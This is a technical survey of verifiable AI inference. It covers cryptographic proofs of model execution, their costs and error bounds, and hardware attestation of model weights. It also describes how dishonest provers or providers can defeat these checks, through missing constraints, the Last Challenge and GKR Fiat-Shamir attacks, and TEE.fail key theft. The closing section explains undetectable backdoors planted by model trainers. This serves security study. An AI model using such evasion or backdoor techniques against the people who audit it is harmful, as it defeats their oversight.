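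To test whether a model is causal, one can run it twice with different later tokens and compare the results at the earlier positions. If the model failed this test, a one-pass proof could certify an answer that the model would never have written token by token. Inspecting the attention mask, the part of the program that blocks later positions, is a weaker test and is not enough to show that a model is causal. *The Mask Is Not the Model* (2026) describes an experiment in which this inspection detected none of 192 deliberately inserted faults, and an audit that found the same error in two released implementations.

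### Adding up the errors

A complete proof contains many sum-checks, lookups and openings, and a cheating prover needs only one of them to fail. The simplest upper bound on the chance of cheating successfully is the sum of their failure probabilities. In zkLLMPoT, which is designed to prove evaluation scores, Liang and colleagues calculate this sum for a 512-token run of OPT-1.3B, a small open model. The proof uses a field of about 2^255 elements.

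| Source of error | Bound |
|---|---|
| Largest sum-check: 23 rounds of degree 4, or 92/2^255 | below 2^-248 |
| Largest lookup: 2^23 values in a table of 2^12 rows | about 2^-220 |
| All 1,926 sum-checks and lookups | below 2^-209 |
| Openings of the commitments | 2^-128, assumed |
| Breaking the commitment by computing discrete logarithms | 2^-128, assumed |
| Total | about 2^-127 |

This gives a figure of about 127 bits of security, which comes almost entirely from the two assumed terms because the calculated errors are about 2^82 times smaller. A larger model would need more sum-checks and lookups, but even a million times as many would leave the figure at about 127 bits.

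The assumed terms depend on the attacker's computing power. The best general attack on discrete logarithms in a group of this size succeeds with probability of about t²/2^255 after t steps, so the 2^-128 figure applies to an attacker who stops after about 2^63 steps. An attacker who continued to 2^80 steps would succeed with probability of about 2^-95, and a large quantum computer could compute the logarithms. The bound also assumes that the auditor chooses the challenges. If they came from a hash instead, the calculated errors would have to be multiplied by the number of attempts, but at 2^-209 they would still be very small.

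Solberg's bound for Sable is 103.4 bits, and its weakest point is the inspection of 153 positions. Each inspection misses a bad encoding with probability at most about 0.717, so all 153 miss it with probability at most about 2^-73.4. The hash puzzle adds 30 bits by making each attempt require more computation. The 103.4-bit total is per hash, so an attacker who computes 2^80 hashes has at most about a 2^-23 chance of success. Solberg also says that no published theorem covers the exact combination of techniques in the commitment, so that step rests on a new argument assembled from known results.

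These figures bound the chance of proving a false statement about the equations that the developers wrote down. If the equations leave out a range check, a prover can satisfy them with a wrong answer without relying on chance. Developers may also leave out part of the model on purpose. In *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference*, Liang and colleagues prove the polynomial part of a specially designed transformer and take its normalisation factors as given, so their proof does not show that those factors are correct.

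## What proofs of model execution cost and where they have failed

A client can check a proof of model execution in seconds, but a provider needs far more computing to produce the proof than to run the model. *zkComposer* (Sanjaya, Giannoula and colleagues, 2026) reports times for running and proving GPT-2, OpenAI's 124-million-parameter model from 2019, on a machine with 192 processor cores. The model processed 64 tokens in about 95 milliseconds. The proof system zkGPT took 147.7 seconds to prove the same run, about 1,560 times as long.

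Xue and colleagues cite benchmarks in which proving takes at least 10,000 times as long as running the model, whereas Solberg reports a factor of 41 to 50 for Sable. At 4,096 tokens, Sable needs 22.6 milliseconds of proving per token, so running the model must take about half a millisecond per token. Models reach that speed when they process existing text in one pass. They generate new text much more slowly, so Sable probably increases a user's total wait by less than a factor of 41 to 50.

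### The systems compared

zkLLM, from 2024, was an early system for models with billions of parameters. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, concentrated on GPT-2 and proved a run in under 25 seconds, 185 times as fast as an earlier system. But zkGPT gains little from extra processors. When Sanjaya and colleagues went from 16 threads to 192, its proving time fell only from 160.5 to 147.7 seconds, because the cores were waiting for data from memory.

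zkComposer proves GPT-2's 12 layers in parallel. Neighbouring proofs share one commitment to the numbers that pass between them, so a prover cannot change those numbers at the boundary. The system reduced the proving time to 30.6 seconds on the same machine. DeepProve, zkAgent and Sable instead save work by proving a whole answer in one pass.

| System | Model | Hardware | What the proof covers | Proving time | Proof size | Verification time |
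|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B, 2,048 tokens | GPU | One run of the model (disputed) | 388 s, or 620 s on an A100 | 183 kB | 2.36 s |
| zkGPT | GPT-2, 32 tokens | 32-thread CPU | One run of the model (disputed) | 21.8 s | 101 kB | 0.35 s |
| zkComposer | GPT-2, 64 tokens | 192-core CPU | Same as zkGPT | 30.6 s | 269 kB | 0.27 s |
| NanoZK | GPT-2 (projected) | One GPU | Every layer | About 14 min | 83 kB | About 6 min |
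| DeepProve | GPT-2 | One machine | All generated tokens | 0.34 s per token | | 1 to 3.7 s |
| DeepProve | Gemma 3 | One machine | All generated tokens | 0.70 s per token | | 1 to 3.7 s |
| zkAgent | GPT-2, 512 tokens | | Whole transcript, with tool results | 0.40 s per token | | 0.42 s |
| Sable | About 32 billion parameters, 4,096 tokens | One 96 GB GPU | Whole answer, with sampling; not zero-knowledge | 0.023 s per token | | |

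DeepProve proves about 174 tokens a minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3. Gailly and colleagues raised the rate to 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over several machines.

These figures come from different machines and text lengths, and some of them disagree. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) gives 388 seconds for zkLLM, but zkLLM's original tests took 620. The gap is larger for zkGPT, which took Sanjaya and colleagues almost seven times as long to run as it took Qu's team, with twice as many tokens but on a much bigger machine. This is probably in part because Sanjaya and colleagues counted the time needed to commit to the weights, which a provider has to do only once per model.

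The NanoZK row is a projection. GPT-2 uses 768 numbers per position, but *NanoZK* reports measurements of complete layers only up to 128 numbers per position, at which size one layer took 94 seconds on a CPU. The projected time for a GPT-2 layer on a GPU is 68 seconds, or 14 minutes for all 12 layers. The paper compares the 68 seconds for a single layer with zkGPT's 21.8 seconds for the whole model, which makes the two systems look closer than they are.

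Memory can be as much of an obstacle as time. zkGPT needed 240 GB for 64 tokens and 532 GB for 256. zkComposer can prove the layers one after another in 32 GB, but then takes 288.5 seconds.

The systems also differ in strength. zkGPT uses the BN254 group, which provides about 100 bits of security rather than the usual 128. *NanoZK* gives a total error of 3 × 10^-37, but this is the sum of 102 terms, each assumed to be at most 2^-128.

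### Which part of the inference a proof covers

Gailly and colleagues describe DeepProve as the first efficient system for verifying a model's full output. They consider zkGPT a partial implementation for a single token and say zkLLM covers only particular components, such as softmax. Wang and colleagues, who developed zkAgent, write that earlier systems prove the transformer's computation but not the steps around it, including the lookup that turns tokens into numbers and the choice of the next token.

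Others describe the same systems more generously. Qu and colleagues say that zkGPT proves GPT-2 inference. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) cites zkLLM's result of close to 15 minutes for a 13-billion-parameter model as the time to prove a full forward pass (one run of the model over a text).

Much of this dispute is about what counts as inference. A sound proof of one forward pass does not necessarily show that the provider chose the next token correctly, or that the same model produced the rest of the answer. The criticism of zkLLM is more serious, because valid proofs of separate components do not prove a forward pass unless something links them. Before comparing speeds, a buyer should therefore ask exactly what statement the verifier checks.

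The definition also affects the claimed improvements. Wang and colleagues report verification times of 0.42 seconds for zkAgent and 4,361 seconds for zkGPT on a 512-token transcript. The zkGPT figure is based on a separate proof for every token, but Qu and colleagues did not design zkGPT to be used that way.

### The distance from frontier models

Sable's models have about 260 times as many parameters as GPT-2. The largest model in any of these experiments is Llama-2-70B, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters, in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026). That system proves a sample of the model's layers, and its result for this model comes from a single run. Its developers also generated their own test parameters for the commitment scheme. In a real deployment, nobody must know the secret number used to generate these parameters, because anyone who knew it could forge openings.

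Companies rarely publish the sizes of their leading models, but some open models are far larger than any of these. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters, and Kimi K2, from July 2025, has about a trillion. For each token, DeepSeek-V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters and Kimi K2 only 32 billion, so the matrix arithmetic per token might be similar to that of Sable's models. But the prover would have to commit to all the weights and prove that the model selected the right part of the network for each token.

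Text length is another limitation. Solberg's longest proofs cover 16,384 tokens and take 24.3 milliseconds per token. An AI agent can process a million tokens on a long task, which would take nearly seven hours to prove at that rate, and longer in practice because attention requires more computation per token as the text grows. Batching helps with short texts. Proving four 4,096-token sequences together took only 2.74 times as long as proving one, but GPU memory limits how many fit in a batch.

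Faster chips would help less than their specifications suggest because, as *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* explains, speeding up one operation matters only in proportion to its share of the total time. In one breakdown of a 16,384-token Sable proof, the main proving pass took about 55% of the time, so making it ten times as fast would only halve the total. *OpenLLM* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) makes proofs easier to build by providing reusable proofs for individual operations, which developers can combine for different architectures.

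Proving a model's training takes even more computation. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* cites proving times of two to four minutes for a single step of a light form of fine-tuning on models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself.

A provider could reduce the cost by proving only some of its answers. At Sable's ratio, proving one answer in 100 would add 41% to 50% to the cost of running the model. The provider must not know in advance which answers it will have to prove.

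### Checking a few random paths

Anchuri and colleagues reduce the work within each answer. Instead of proving every step, the provider commits to the execution trace, a list of the values that all the neurons took during the run, and the client checks a few of them:

1. The client picks a neuron in the output layer at random. The provider reveals its value and the values of all the neurons that feed into it.
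2. The client recomputes the neuron's value from those inputs and the committed weights, and rejects the answer if the two do not match.
3. The client picks one of the input neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the prompt.

The provider commits to the trace with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes that lets it reveal single entries without sending the whole trace. Committing took 5.8 milliseconds and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. Anchuri and colleagues give 388 seconds for the provider's work in zkLLM, which is more than 60,000 times the commitment time. The proof is larger, at about 3.4 MB.

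The first idea was to check single neurons anywhere in the network. That works badly because two models' traces tend to differ noticeably only in the later layers, so a check in an early layer would usually pass even for the wrong model. A path of neurons through the network always includes the later layers, and it ends at the prompt, which the provider cannot alter.

The commitment still has cryptographic strength, so the provider cannot change the trace afterwards. But inferring that the answer is right from the consistency of the sampled paths relies on a statistical property, not a cryptographic guarantee. Anchuri and colleagues call this property trace separation, meaning that two models with very different outputs also differ at many places inside. They tested it on image classifiers and on Llama-2-7B, and substantially different models never passed. They conclude that the probability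 of failure is negligible, but under the 3/n rule no feasible number of trials could show that, and the result covers only substitutions like the ones tested.

The polynomials in a full proof spread a small error across many positions, but a raw trace doesn't. Suppose a provider changes one value in a layer of 4,096 neurons and computes everything after it honestly. Only that neuron is inconsistent with its inputs, so checking a path through one randomly chosen neuron in the layer will catch the change about once in 4,096 tries. Whether such a small change can steer a model to a chosen wrong answer is an empirical question. Anchuri and colleagues tried three kinds of forgery, including one that swaps the scores of possible outputs, and none escaped detection, though a better attack might.

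The formal guarantee is also narrower, covering only a provider that substitutes a model with substantially different behaviour. A slightly more compressed copy of the right model may fall outside it, and customers have reason to worry about that substitution. The method is not zero-knowledge, because the client sees some of the model's internal values.

A check that often misses cheating can still be enough for some purposes. If a provider cheats on every query and each check has a 10% chance of catching it, checking 44 queries gives a 99% chance of catching it at least once. A large penalty could then make cheating unprofitable. Anchuri and colleagues also describe a version that uses two servers and assumes at least one is honest. If the servers' answers differ, the client finds the first step where they disagree by repeatedly halving the disputed part of the computation, and then needs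 to check only that step.

An intermediate approach gives full proofs for a random selection of layers. According to *NanoZK*, checking half the layers has at least a 50% chance of detecting tampering, so ten independent audits have at least a 99.9% chance of catching a provider that tampers every time. The paper also proposes checking the most sensitive layers first, but a provider that can predict which layers will be checked can tamper with the others.

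Replacing the client's random choice of layers with a hash is risky if the provider can retry. If one of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers is false and the hash selects half of them, the provider needs only two attempts on average to get a selection that misses the false layer. *Seal, Then Sample* includes experiments on such retries and on drawing the selection from a public source of randomness.

### Missing constraints

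Sampling saves time but carries a known risk of error. A full proof's theoretical risk of error can be negligible, but if the developers left a constraint out of their equations, a dishonest prover can still succeed every time.

Xue and colleagues write that missing constraints in deployed zero-knowledge systems have let attackers forge transactions and bypass verification entirely, though their examples of actual attacks come from outside machine learning. The closest case in a language model prover is the rounding step in Sable that accepted false results, which Solberg found and fixed during development. But model provers depend on the same kinds of range checks and lookups, and their circuits (the systems of equations that describe the computation) can be very large, with up to 25.3 million constraints in those that Xue and colleagues analysed. A client would have no sign of a forgery,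 because it sees only the proof, and the proof would be valid.

Their tool for removing redundant checks, published in September 2026, addresses one way developers could introduce such gaps while trying to speed up proofs. The tool works out the range each value must lie in and records which constraints that range depends on, so it never removes two checks that rely on each other. Removing the redundant checks reduced proving time by 33.4% on average.

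It does not look for constraints that were missing from the original circuit, so any false solutions that circuit accepted remain. The existing Halo2 analyzer reports values that no constraint restricts, but it cannot detect a constraint that is too weak.

Deciding whether the other constraints imply a given check is co-NP-hard, so probably no tool can be both fast and right in every case. Developers can combine automated analysis with random searches for false solutions, like the one that exposed Sable's rounding step, and with a second implementation by an independent team.

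### The Last Challenge Attack

An error in the verifier can be just as damaging. In September 2023, auditors examined software that was going to verify proofs for Linea, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. *The Last Challenge Attack on Fiat-Shamir in KZG-based SNARKs* (Ciobotaru, Peter and Velichkov) describes a flaw that would have let a malicious prover forge a proof of any false statement with probability 1. The auditors found the flaw before release, and the maintainers of gnark, the affected library, published a fix and a critical security advisory that October.

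The proof system used KZG, a polynomial commitment scheme with very short openings. A verifier often has to check several openings, and it saves time by combining them into a single equation with a random number. The values being checked must be fixed before the prover learns that number. For example, to check that a and b are both zero, a verifier can draw a random u and check that a + ub = 0. If a and b are already fixed and are not both zero, they pass for at most one value of u. But if the prover learns u first, it can pass by choosing any nonzero b and setting a to −ub.

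The flawed verifier computed u from a hash that left out the two opening proofs, so the prover could know u before choosing them. Only the verifier uses u, and only at the end, which may be why the omission looked harmless. Ciobotaru and colleagues prove that the interactive version is secure when the verifier draws u after all the other messages.

The flaw can affect any software that combines KZG openings at two or more points in this way. *Seal, Then Sample* uses a KZG-based commitment, so its developers need to get this step right, but there is no evidence that they made the same mistake. NanoZK, zkGPT and Sable use other commitment schemes and do not have this weakness, though the general error of computing a challenge from an incomplete hash is possible in any of them.

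The fix is to apply the usual Fiat–Shamir rule to the last challenge too, by including the opening proofs in its hash. Developers can test for omissions by changing each part of a proof in turn and checking that every later challenge changes.

### When the hash is part of the circuit

A proof system that hashes everything may still accept proofs of false statements. In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) studied GKR, the layer-by-layer sum-check protocol that zkGPT and zkComposer use. For every hash function, they construct a circuit and a proof that makes the verifier accept a false statement about it. The circuit contains the hash function itself, so it can compute the challenges that the hash will produce.

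Cryptographers already knew that the Fiat–Shamir transform could fail, but all the earlier examples were protocols designed to make it fail. GKR is a standard protocol in practical use. The failure of Fiat–Shamir on GKR does not contradict the security proofs in the random oracle model. Those proofs assume a truly random function, which no circuit can contain, whereas every real hash function is a short program that a circuit can include.

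Khovratovich and colleagues go further and show that any circuit can be altered so that it still computes the same function but lets someone prove any output they like. Testing the altered circuit would not reveal the change. To rely on a proof, a client therefore has to know how the circuit computes its function as well as which function it computes.

This attack does not break the existing provers for language models. It works only on circuits that can compute the proof system's hash function, and an ordinary transformer does not need to contain that function. The danger arises when the provider supplies the circuit or the compiler that generates it. Clients or auditors can avoid this by generating the circuit themselves from a published architecture. Proof system designers can also choose a hash function too complex for the permitted circuits to compute.

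When the weights are secret, there is some doubt about whether the published attack applies, because weights determine what a network computes, and a large enough network could in principle compute a hash. The attack works by changing the circuit, and extending it to a fixed architecture where the provider controls only the weights would require a new argument. An auditor can avoid the problem altogether by choosing the challenges live.

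## Hardware attestation of model weights

A provider can avoid most of the computation a proof requires by running the model on a processor that signs a report of what it has loaded. The report, called an attestation, comes from a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to read or alter. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are TEEs for servers that isolate a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system) from the system that hosts it. NVIDIA extended the protection to GPUs with its Hopper generation (including the H100 and H200) and kept it in Blackwell (including the B200 and B300). Companies sell the combination as confidential computing.

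The security writer Bruce Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that a TEE separates the roles of running the chip, securing it, and controlling the data on it. A client who distrusts the provider can rely on Intel and NVIDIA instead.

### From a key in the chip to a signed report

NVIDIA publishes few details of its design. Gu, Valdez and colleagues, in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, reconstructed the process for the H100, partly by intercepting messages between NVIDIA's software and the chip. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026), in *ENCLAVEX*, describe the Intel side as well. On a machine with both chips, attestation works roughly like this:

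1. NVIDIA burns a secret device key into each GPU at the factory and issues a certificate for the matching public key. Intel certifies a key for each of its processors.
2. As the virtual machine starts, the system hashes each piece of software before running it. The processor keeps the results in registers that software can extend but not overwrite. A new measurement m changes a register from v to H(v ‖ m), where H is a hash function and ‖ joins two strings. The final value depends on every component and on their order.
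3. The GPU mixes its secret with measurements of its firmware to derive an attestation key, so different firmware would produce a different key. The device key signs a certificate for the attestation key.
4. The verifier sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before. The signed evidence has to include the nonce, so the operator cannot reuse an old report.
5. A protected Intel program signs a report containing the register values. The signed report is called a quote.
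6. The GPU signs its own report, which has 64 records for the hashes of components such as firmware and configuration settings.
7. The verifier checks the certificates. The GPU's chain has five, ending in NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, since a compromised driver could supply a false one, and asks an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the others.
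8. The verifier compares the measurements with expected values. NVIDIA publishes signed lists of these for its firmware and drivers. For the virtual machine, they have to come from whoever built the software image.

If everything matches, the verifier can release secrets to the machine, such as the key that decrypts a model. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, this typically happens once, at startup, so it does not delay individual answers.

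The verifier also needs to know that the two reports belong together, because an operator could pair a quote from one machine with a GPU report from another. One solution is to put the GPU's report in the quote's user-data field, which software can fill in before the Intel program signs the quote. The same field can tie answers to the attested machine. The virtual machine generates a key pair after it starts and puts a hash of the public key in the field. The client accepts only answers signed with the matching secret key.

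### Bringing the weights under the signature

These measurements don't necessarily include the model's weights. The GPU's report identifies its firmware and driver, and the quote usually covers the software that starts the virtual machine. Suppose this software includes a server program that loads whatever model it finds in a certain folder. If the operator replaces a 70-billion-parameter model with a 7-billion-parameter one, all the measurements stay the same and the attestation still passes. The client can verify that the advertised program is running, but not which model it loaded.

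The simplest remedy is to put a hash of the weights inside the measured image, along with code that loads only a file with that hash. Changing the expected hash would then change the image's measurement, which the verifier would detect. Linux's dm-verity component can do this with a hash tree, checking each block of a disk as software reads it.

Alternatively, measured code can hash the weights when it loads them and extend a register with the result. One image can then serve many models, and the quote shows which of them the machine loaded. Schambach and colleagues use a similar method for applications. A module in the measured operating system hashes the running program, signs the hash, and sends it to a service that releases decryption keys only if the user's policy allows that program.

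Hashing the weights adds modest work. At 2 GB per second, a terabyte takes a little over eight minutes, and a hash tree can split the computation across several processor cores.

With either method, the client still depends on the measured code, because the processor signs whatever value that code puts in the register. A program that always recorded the hash of the advertised model, whatever it had loaded, would still produce a valid quote. Outsiders therefore need to be able to read the source code, build the image themselves, and get the same measurement. If the operator publishes only an expected measurement, a match shows that the machine is running the operator's chosen image but not what that image does.

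A hash of the main weights can also leave out things that affect the answers. The operator might put hidden instructions before the prompt or add an adapter, which is a small set of extra weights that modifies the model. The measured code has to control or record these too.

An attested virtual machine also has to keep people out. Schambach and colleagues point out that an administrator of Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing servers, can open a command line inside one and act as its most privileged user. The administrator could then replace the model without changing the measurements taken at startup. Software bugs can also make this possible, and NVIDIA lists application vulnerabilities among the problems that its confidential containers do not cover.

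Companies with secret weights often want attestation to protect those weights from theft. NVIDIA has published a design that lets developers deploy proprietary models on computers that their customers control. In such an arrangement, the developer can send the weights encrypted and release the key only to a machine that passes attestation. This does not by itself prove which weights produced an answer, because the same machine might be able to load others.

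### Signed model files

Developers can also sign a hash of a model file. A valid signature shows that the file came from the holder of the secret key and that nobody has altered it since.

A developer's signature on a model file does not show that any computer is running the file. A provider can keep a correctly signed model on disk and answer customers with a cheaper one. Attestation with a weight hash shows which weights are running, but not who made them. To combine the two methods, measured code can check the developer's signature before loading a model, then record the hash in the quote. The code should also check the version, because the signature on an old, faulty model remains valid after the developer withdraws the model.

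### Two guarantees of very different strength

A verifier can accept a false claim about weights in several ways, and the probabilities add up to an upper bound:

Pr[false claim accepted] ≤ Pr[forged signature or hash collision] + Pr[attacker has a certified key] + Pr[measured software is faulty].

The first term is negligible under standard assumptions. Intel's quotes use ECDSA signatures on a 256-bit elliptic curve, and the best known attack on an ordinary computer takes about 2^128 operations. A large quantum computer could break these signatures.

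The second term has no such bound. The assurance that a key never leaves the chip depends on engineering, including circuits, firmware, factory procedures and memory encryption. No reduction shows that extracting the key is as hard as solving a hard mathematical problem. The term also includes the chance that the manufacturer's own certificate keys leak, since anyone who had them could certify a chip that does not exist.

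Allen and colleagues claim that the risk of forgery is negligible for TEEs as well as for cryptographic proofs. For a TEE, the claim holds only if the attacker does not have the key.

Much of the engineering is also hard for outsiders to examine. Gu and colleagues scanned the H100's control registers from the host and found that confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 fields still returned nonzero values, and most of these had no public documentation. They also found that the messages the driver uses to control the GPU had encrypted contents but mostly unencrypted metadata, which a malicious host could alter to repeat, reorder or drop commands. They reported their findings to NVIDIA.

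### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, showed that an attacker with physical access to a server could recover the key that certifies Intel's attestations. The researchers built a device that observes the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. It cost less than $1,000 using second-hand equipment, compared with around $170,000 in earlier work. The traffic is encrypted, but identical data produces identical ciphertext, which leaked enough information to recover the key. The server they attacked had all its updates, and Intel's service rated it as fully trusted.

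With that key, the researchers could sign quotes for virtual machines that had no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation without extracting any key from a GPU, by presenting a genuine report from a different computer as their own. One application they attacked this way was a front end for a language model. Putting the GPU's report inside the quote would not have helped, because they could sign any quote.

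Someone who can sign any measurement can also sign the hash of any model's weights, including those of a model the machine never loaded.

An attacker can use a single stolen key on any computer until somebody discovers the leak and revokes the key, so a verifier that accepts every genuine chip is only as secure as the least secure one. If each of 1,000 machines independently had a 0.1% chance of losing its key, the chance that at least one key had leaked would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%.

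### The vendors' replies

Intel and AMD both responded on 28 October 2025. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the company still considers physical attacks of this type out of scope. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD says it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. Schneier disagrees, arguing that physical access is exactly the threat these systems are supposed to protect against.

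The vendors' position is consistent with their technical documents, which leave physical security to the data centre. But others describe the technology as offering broader protection. Schambach and colleagues list physical attacks such as memory probing among the threats their system should withstand. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) names people with physical access among those who can read unprotected data, and says confidential computing closes this gap.

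The importance of excluding physical attacks depends on who owns the servers. If a provider rents them from a large cloud company, the provider's staff cannot attach devices to the memory, so an attestation is still good evidence even if the provider is dishonest, as long as the cloud company does not help it cheat. If the provider owns the servers, the client is relying on the provider's own physical security to stop the provider from cheating.

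Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said it cannot fix the memory encryption of current processors with an update, and they expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Some operators have started to verify that a machine is in a trusted data centre, or to accept only processors on a list of those known to be in secure locations. These checks reduce the risk but require trust in whoever guards the building.

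AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* also classes another physical attack as out of scope, one that could let an intruder run code on AMD's security processor. AMD still released firmware mitigations for it in December 2025. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* presents Rubin as the third GPU generation with confidential computing. A new GPU would not solve the TEE.fail problem by itself, because the stolen key belonged to the CPU.

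### Measured overheads

The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in confidential mode because the data inside the chip is not encrypted. The delays come from communication between the CPU and the GPU, since data has to be encrypted, placed in a shared staging area, and decrypted on the other side. Commands also take longer.

Asad and Grunseid found that each command on a B200 took about 12 microseconds longer than usual. The serving program vLLM issued about 185 commands for each step of text generation, which would add about 2.2 milliseconds per step. This is close to the measured increase, from 4.51 to 6.79 milliseconds. A program can avoid most of this delay by recording a fixed sequence of commands on the GPU and replaying it with one instruction. In a synthetic test, this reduced the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

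Another large delay comes from copying each new token back to the CPU. Serving programs normally prepare the next step during the copy, but confidential mode forces them to wait. Moving the copy to a separate thread fixes this.

These details explain most of the disagreement among the measurements published in 2026. "Tuned" in the table means the software included changes made for confidential mode.

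| Source | GPUs | Work | Cost of confidential mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schambach and colleagues | One H200 | Llama 3.1 8B | 35–63% less throughput |
| Verma and Drean | H200 and B300 | Text generation, untuned | From about 30% to over 100% more time per token |
| Verma and Drean | Eight H200s | Fine-tuning | 18–32% less throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Fine-tuning | 21–30% less throughput |
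| Yin and Wang | B300 and RTX Pro 6000 | Text generation | 13–27% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, untuned | 34–39% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four or eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, tuned | About 1.5% or 3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training in 16-bit arithmetic | 11–13% more time |
| NVIDIA | B300 | Qwen3.5-397B, tuned | 1–7.5% less throughput |

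In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) report on systems like those of their company, Tinfoil, which runs every model it serves inside a TEE. They saw the performance overhead on Blackwell fall to about 1% with tuned software. Yin and Wang's (2026) results are harder to reconcile with NVIDIA's because both come from B300s. Yin and Wang also attribute the overhead to the link between the virtual machine and the GPU, so differences in software are a likely reason for the discrepancy.

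All five sources have ties to companies that sell confidential computing, so any bias probably understates the slowdown. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but its own results reach 98% in only two of 14 configurations and average about 96%. Performance also drops more for short answers. In Asad and Grunseid's tests on eight GPUs, the loss was 14.4% for 256-token answers and 1.1% for 2,048-token answers.

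In confidential mode, a well-tuned Blackwell server loses roughly 1% to 8% of its performance when generating text of ordinary length. Without tuning, the loss may be a third or more.

### Models that need several GPUs

Large models have to be split across GPUs, which exchange data over NVIDIA's NVLink. Confidential computing on Hopper started with single GPUs, and the system that Gu and colleagues tested could not protect several together. In April 2025, NVIDIA announced general availability of Protected PCIe, an eight-GPU mode for Hopper. It encrypts traffic between CPU and GPU but not NVLink traffic. In a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a respondent called this "an explicit tradeoff between performance and security" and argued that the equipment needed to tap NVLink is hard to obtain.

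Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic, and NVIDIA supports up to eight B200 or B300 GPUs in one protected group. Asad and Grunseid measured about 183 GB of usable memory on each B200, so eight can hold a trillion parameters at one byte each. Verma and Drean ran Kimi K2.6, a successor to the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, on eight B300s.

Going beyond one server is more difficult because confidential mode blocks the usual method of sending data directly from a GPU to the network, so the data has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead this adds. They expect a new standard, TDISP, to make this unnecessary once hardware and drivers support it, by letting devices exchange data directly with a protected virtual machine.

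### A deployed system

Developers from Manifold Labs and Intel built Targon, a Manifold Labs cloud service that rents out computers belonging to anonymous, unvetted owners. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (Patidar, Bindra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Targon uses attestation to protect customers from those owners.

Targon gives each owner a virtual machine with an encrypted disk. It calculates the expected startup measurement in advance and stores it with the disk key. When the machine starts, a small program sends a quote containing the actual measurement to Targon's key service. The service has Intel verify the quote and releases the disk key only if the measurement matches the stored value. If the owner has altered the firmware or the operating system's kernel, the disk stays locked.

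The machine then has to attest again about every 72 minutes. Independent participants called validators send it a new nonce, and it returns a quote that contains the GPU's report. The key service also ties each machine to the internet address it first attested from, which makes it harder for the owner to copy the disk and start the copy elsewhere.

Validators can confirm that a machine responds to a fresh challenge, but they have no access to Intel's verification service, so they pass the quote to Targon's key service, which compares the measurements with its stored values. An outsider who relies on the result therefore trusts Manifold Labs as well as Intel and NVIDIA. The startup measurements cover the firmware and the core of the operating system, so a customer who wants to prove which weights are running would need to add measured code that hashes them.

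Targon is also the kind of deployment that worried Chuang and colleagues, because the machines' owners have unlimited physical access to them. The processors Targon recommends belong to families that Intel lists as affected by TEE.fail. Tying a machine to an internet address does not protect against an owner who attacks it without moving it.

### Compared with proofs of execution

| | Proof of execution | Attestation with a weight hash |
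|---|---|---|
| What the client relies on | Hardness assumptions and complete equations | Chip makers, secret keys, physical security and measured software |
| Computing cost | 41 to 50 times the cost of running the model, for Sable | A few percent when tuned; about double in the worst cases measured |
| Largest models tested | About 32 billion parameters in full, 70 billion by sampling | 397 billion parameters in NVIDIA's tests, and Kimi K2.6 |
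| Version of the model | Integer approximation | The ordinary model |
| Who can see the prompt | The provider | Only the protected machine, if the software keeps it there |

Hardware is currently the only practical way for a company to attest to a leading model. It also works for any program, so it can cover an agent's tools and safety filters without requiring new equations for each one.

Proofs make better long-term evidence than attestation quotes because anyone can check a proof years later, whatever has happened to the computer that produced it. If an attestation key leaks, anyone who obtains it can sign false quotes about the past, so only quotes recorded before the leak remain useful.

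A provider could both attest to every answer and prove a random few. Someone with a stolen key who served the wrong weights would then eventually fail to produce a proof. But the provider would have to serve the integer version of the model to everyone.

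## Backdoors that testing and inspection cannot find

A client can use a proof or an attestation to check which weights produced an answer, but not whether the people who trained those weights hid something in them. Suppose a bank pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. A dishonest company could build in a backdoor, so that a tiny change to any application, such as adding a few cents to the requested amount, turns a rejection into an approval. It could then charge applicants to tell them which change to make.

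Researchers spent years inventing backdoors that evaded existing detectors, then detectors that caught those backdoors, mostly without general proofs for either. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can in some settings plant backdoors that no efficient detector can find.

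### Two kinds of undetectability

In their definition, a backdoor consists of two algorithms. Backdoor takes the place of the honest training algorithm, Train, and produces a classifier h̃ together with a secret key. Activate uses the key to turn an input x into a nearby input x′ that the classifier puts in the opposite class. If the two classes are 1 and −1, then

h̃(x′) = −h̃(x).

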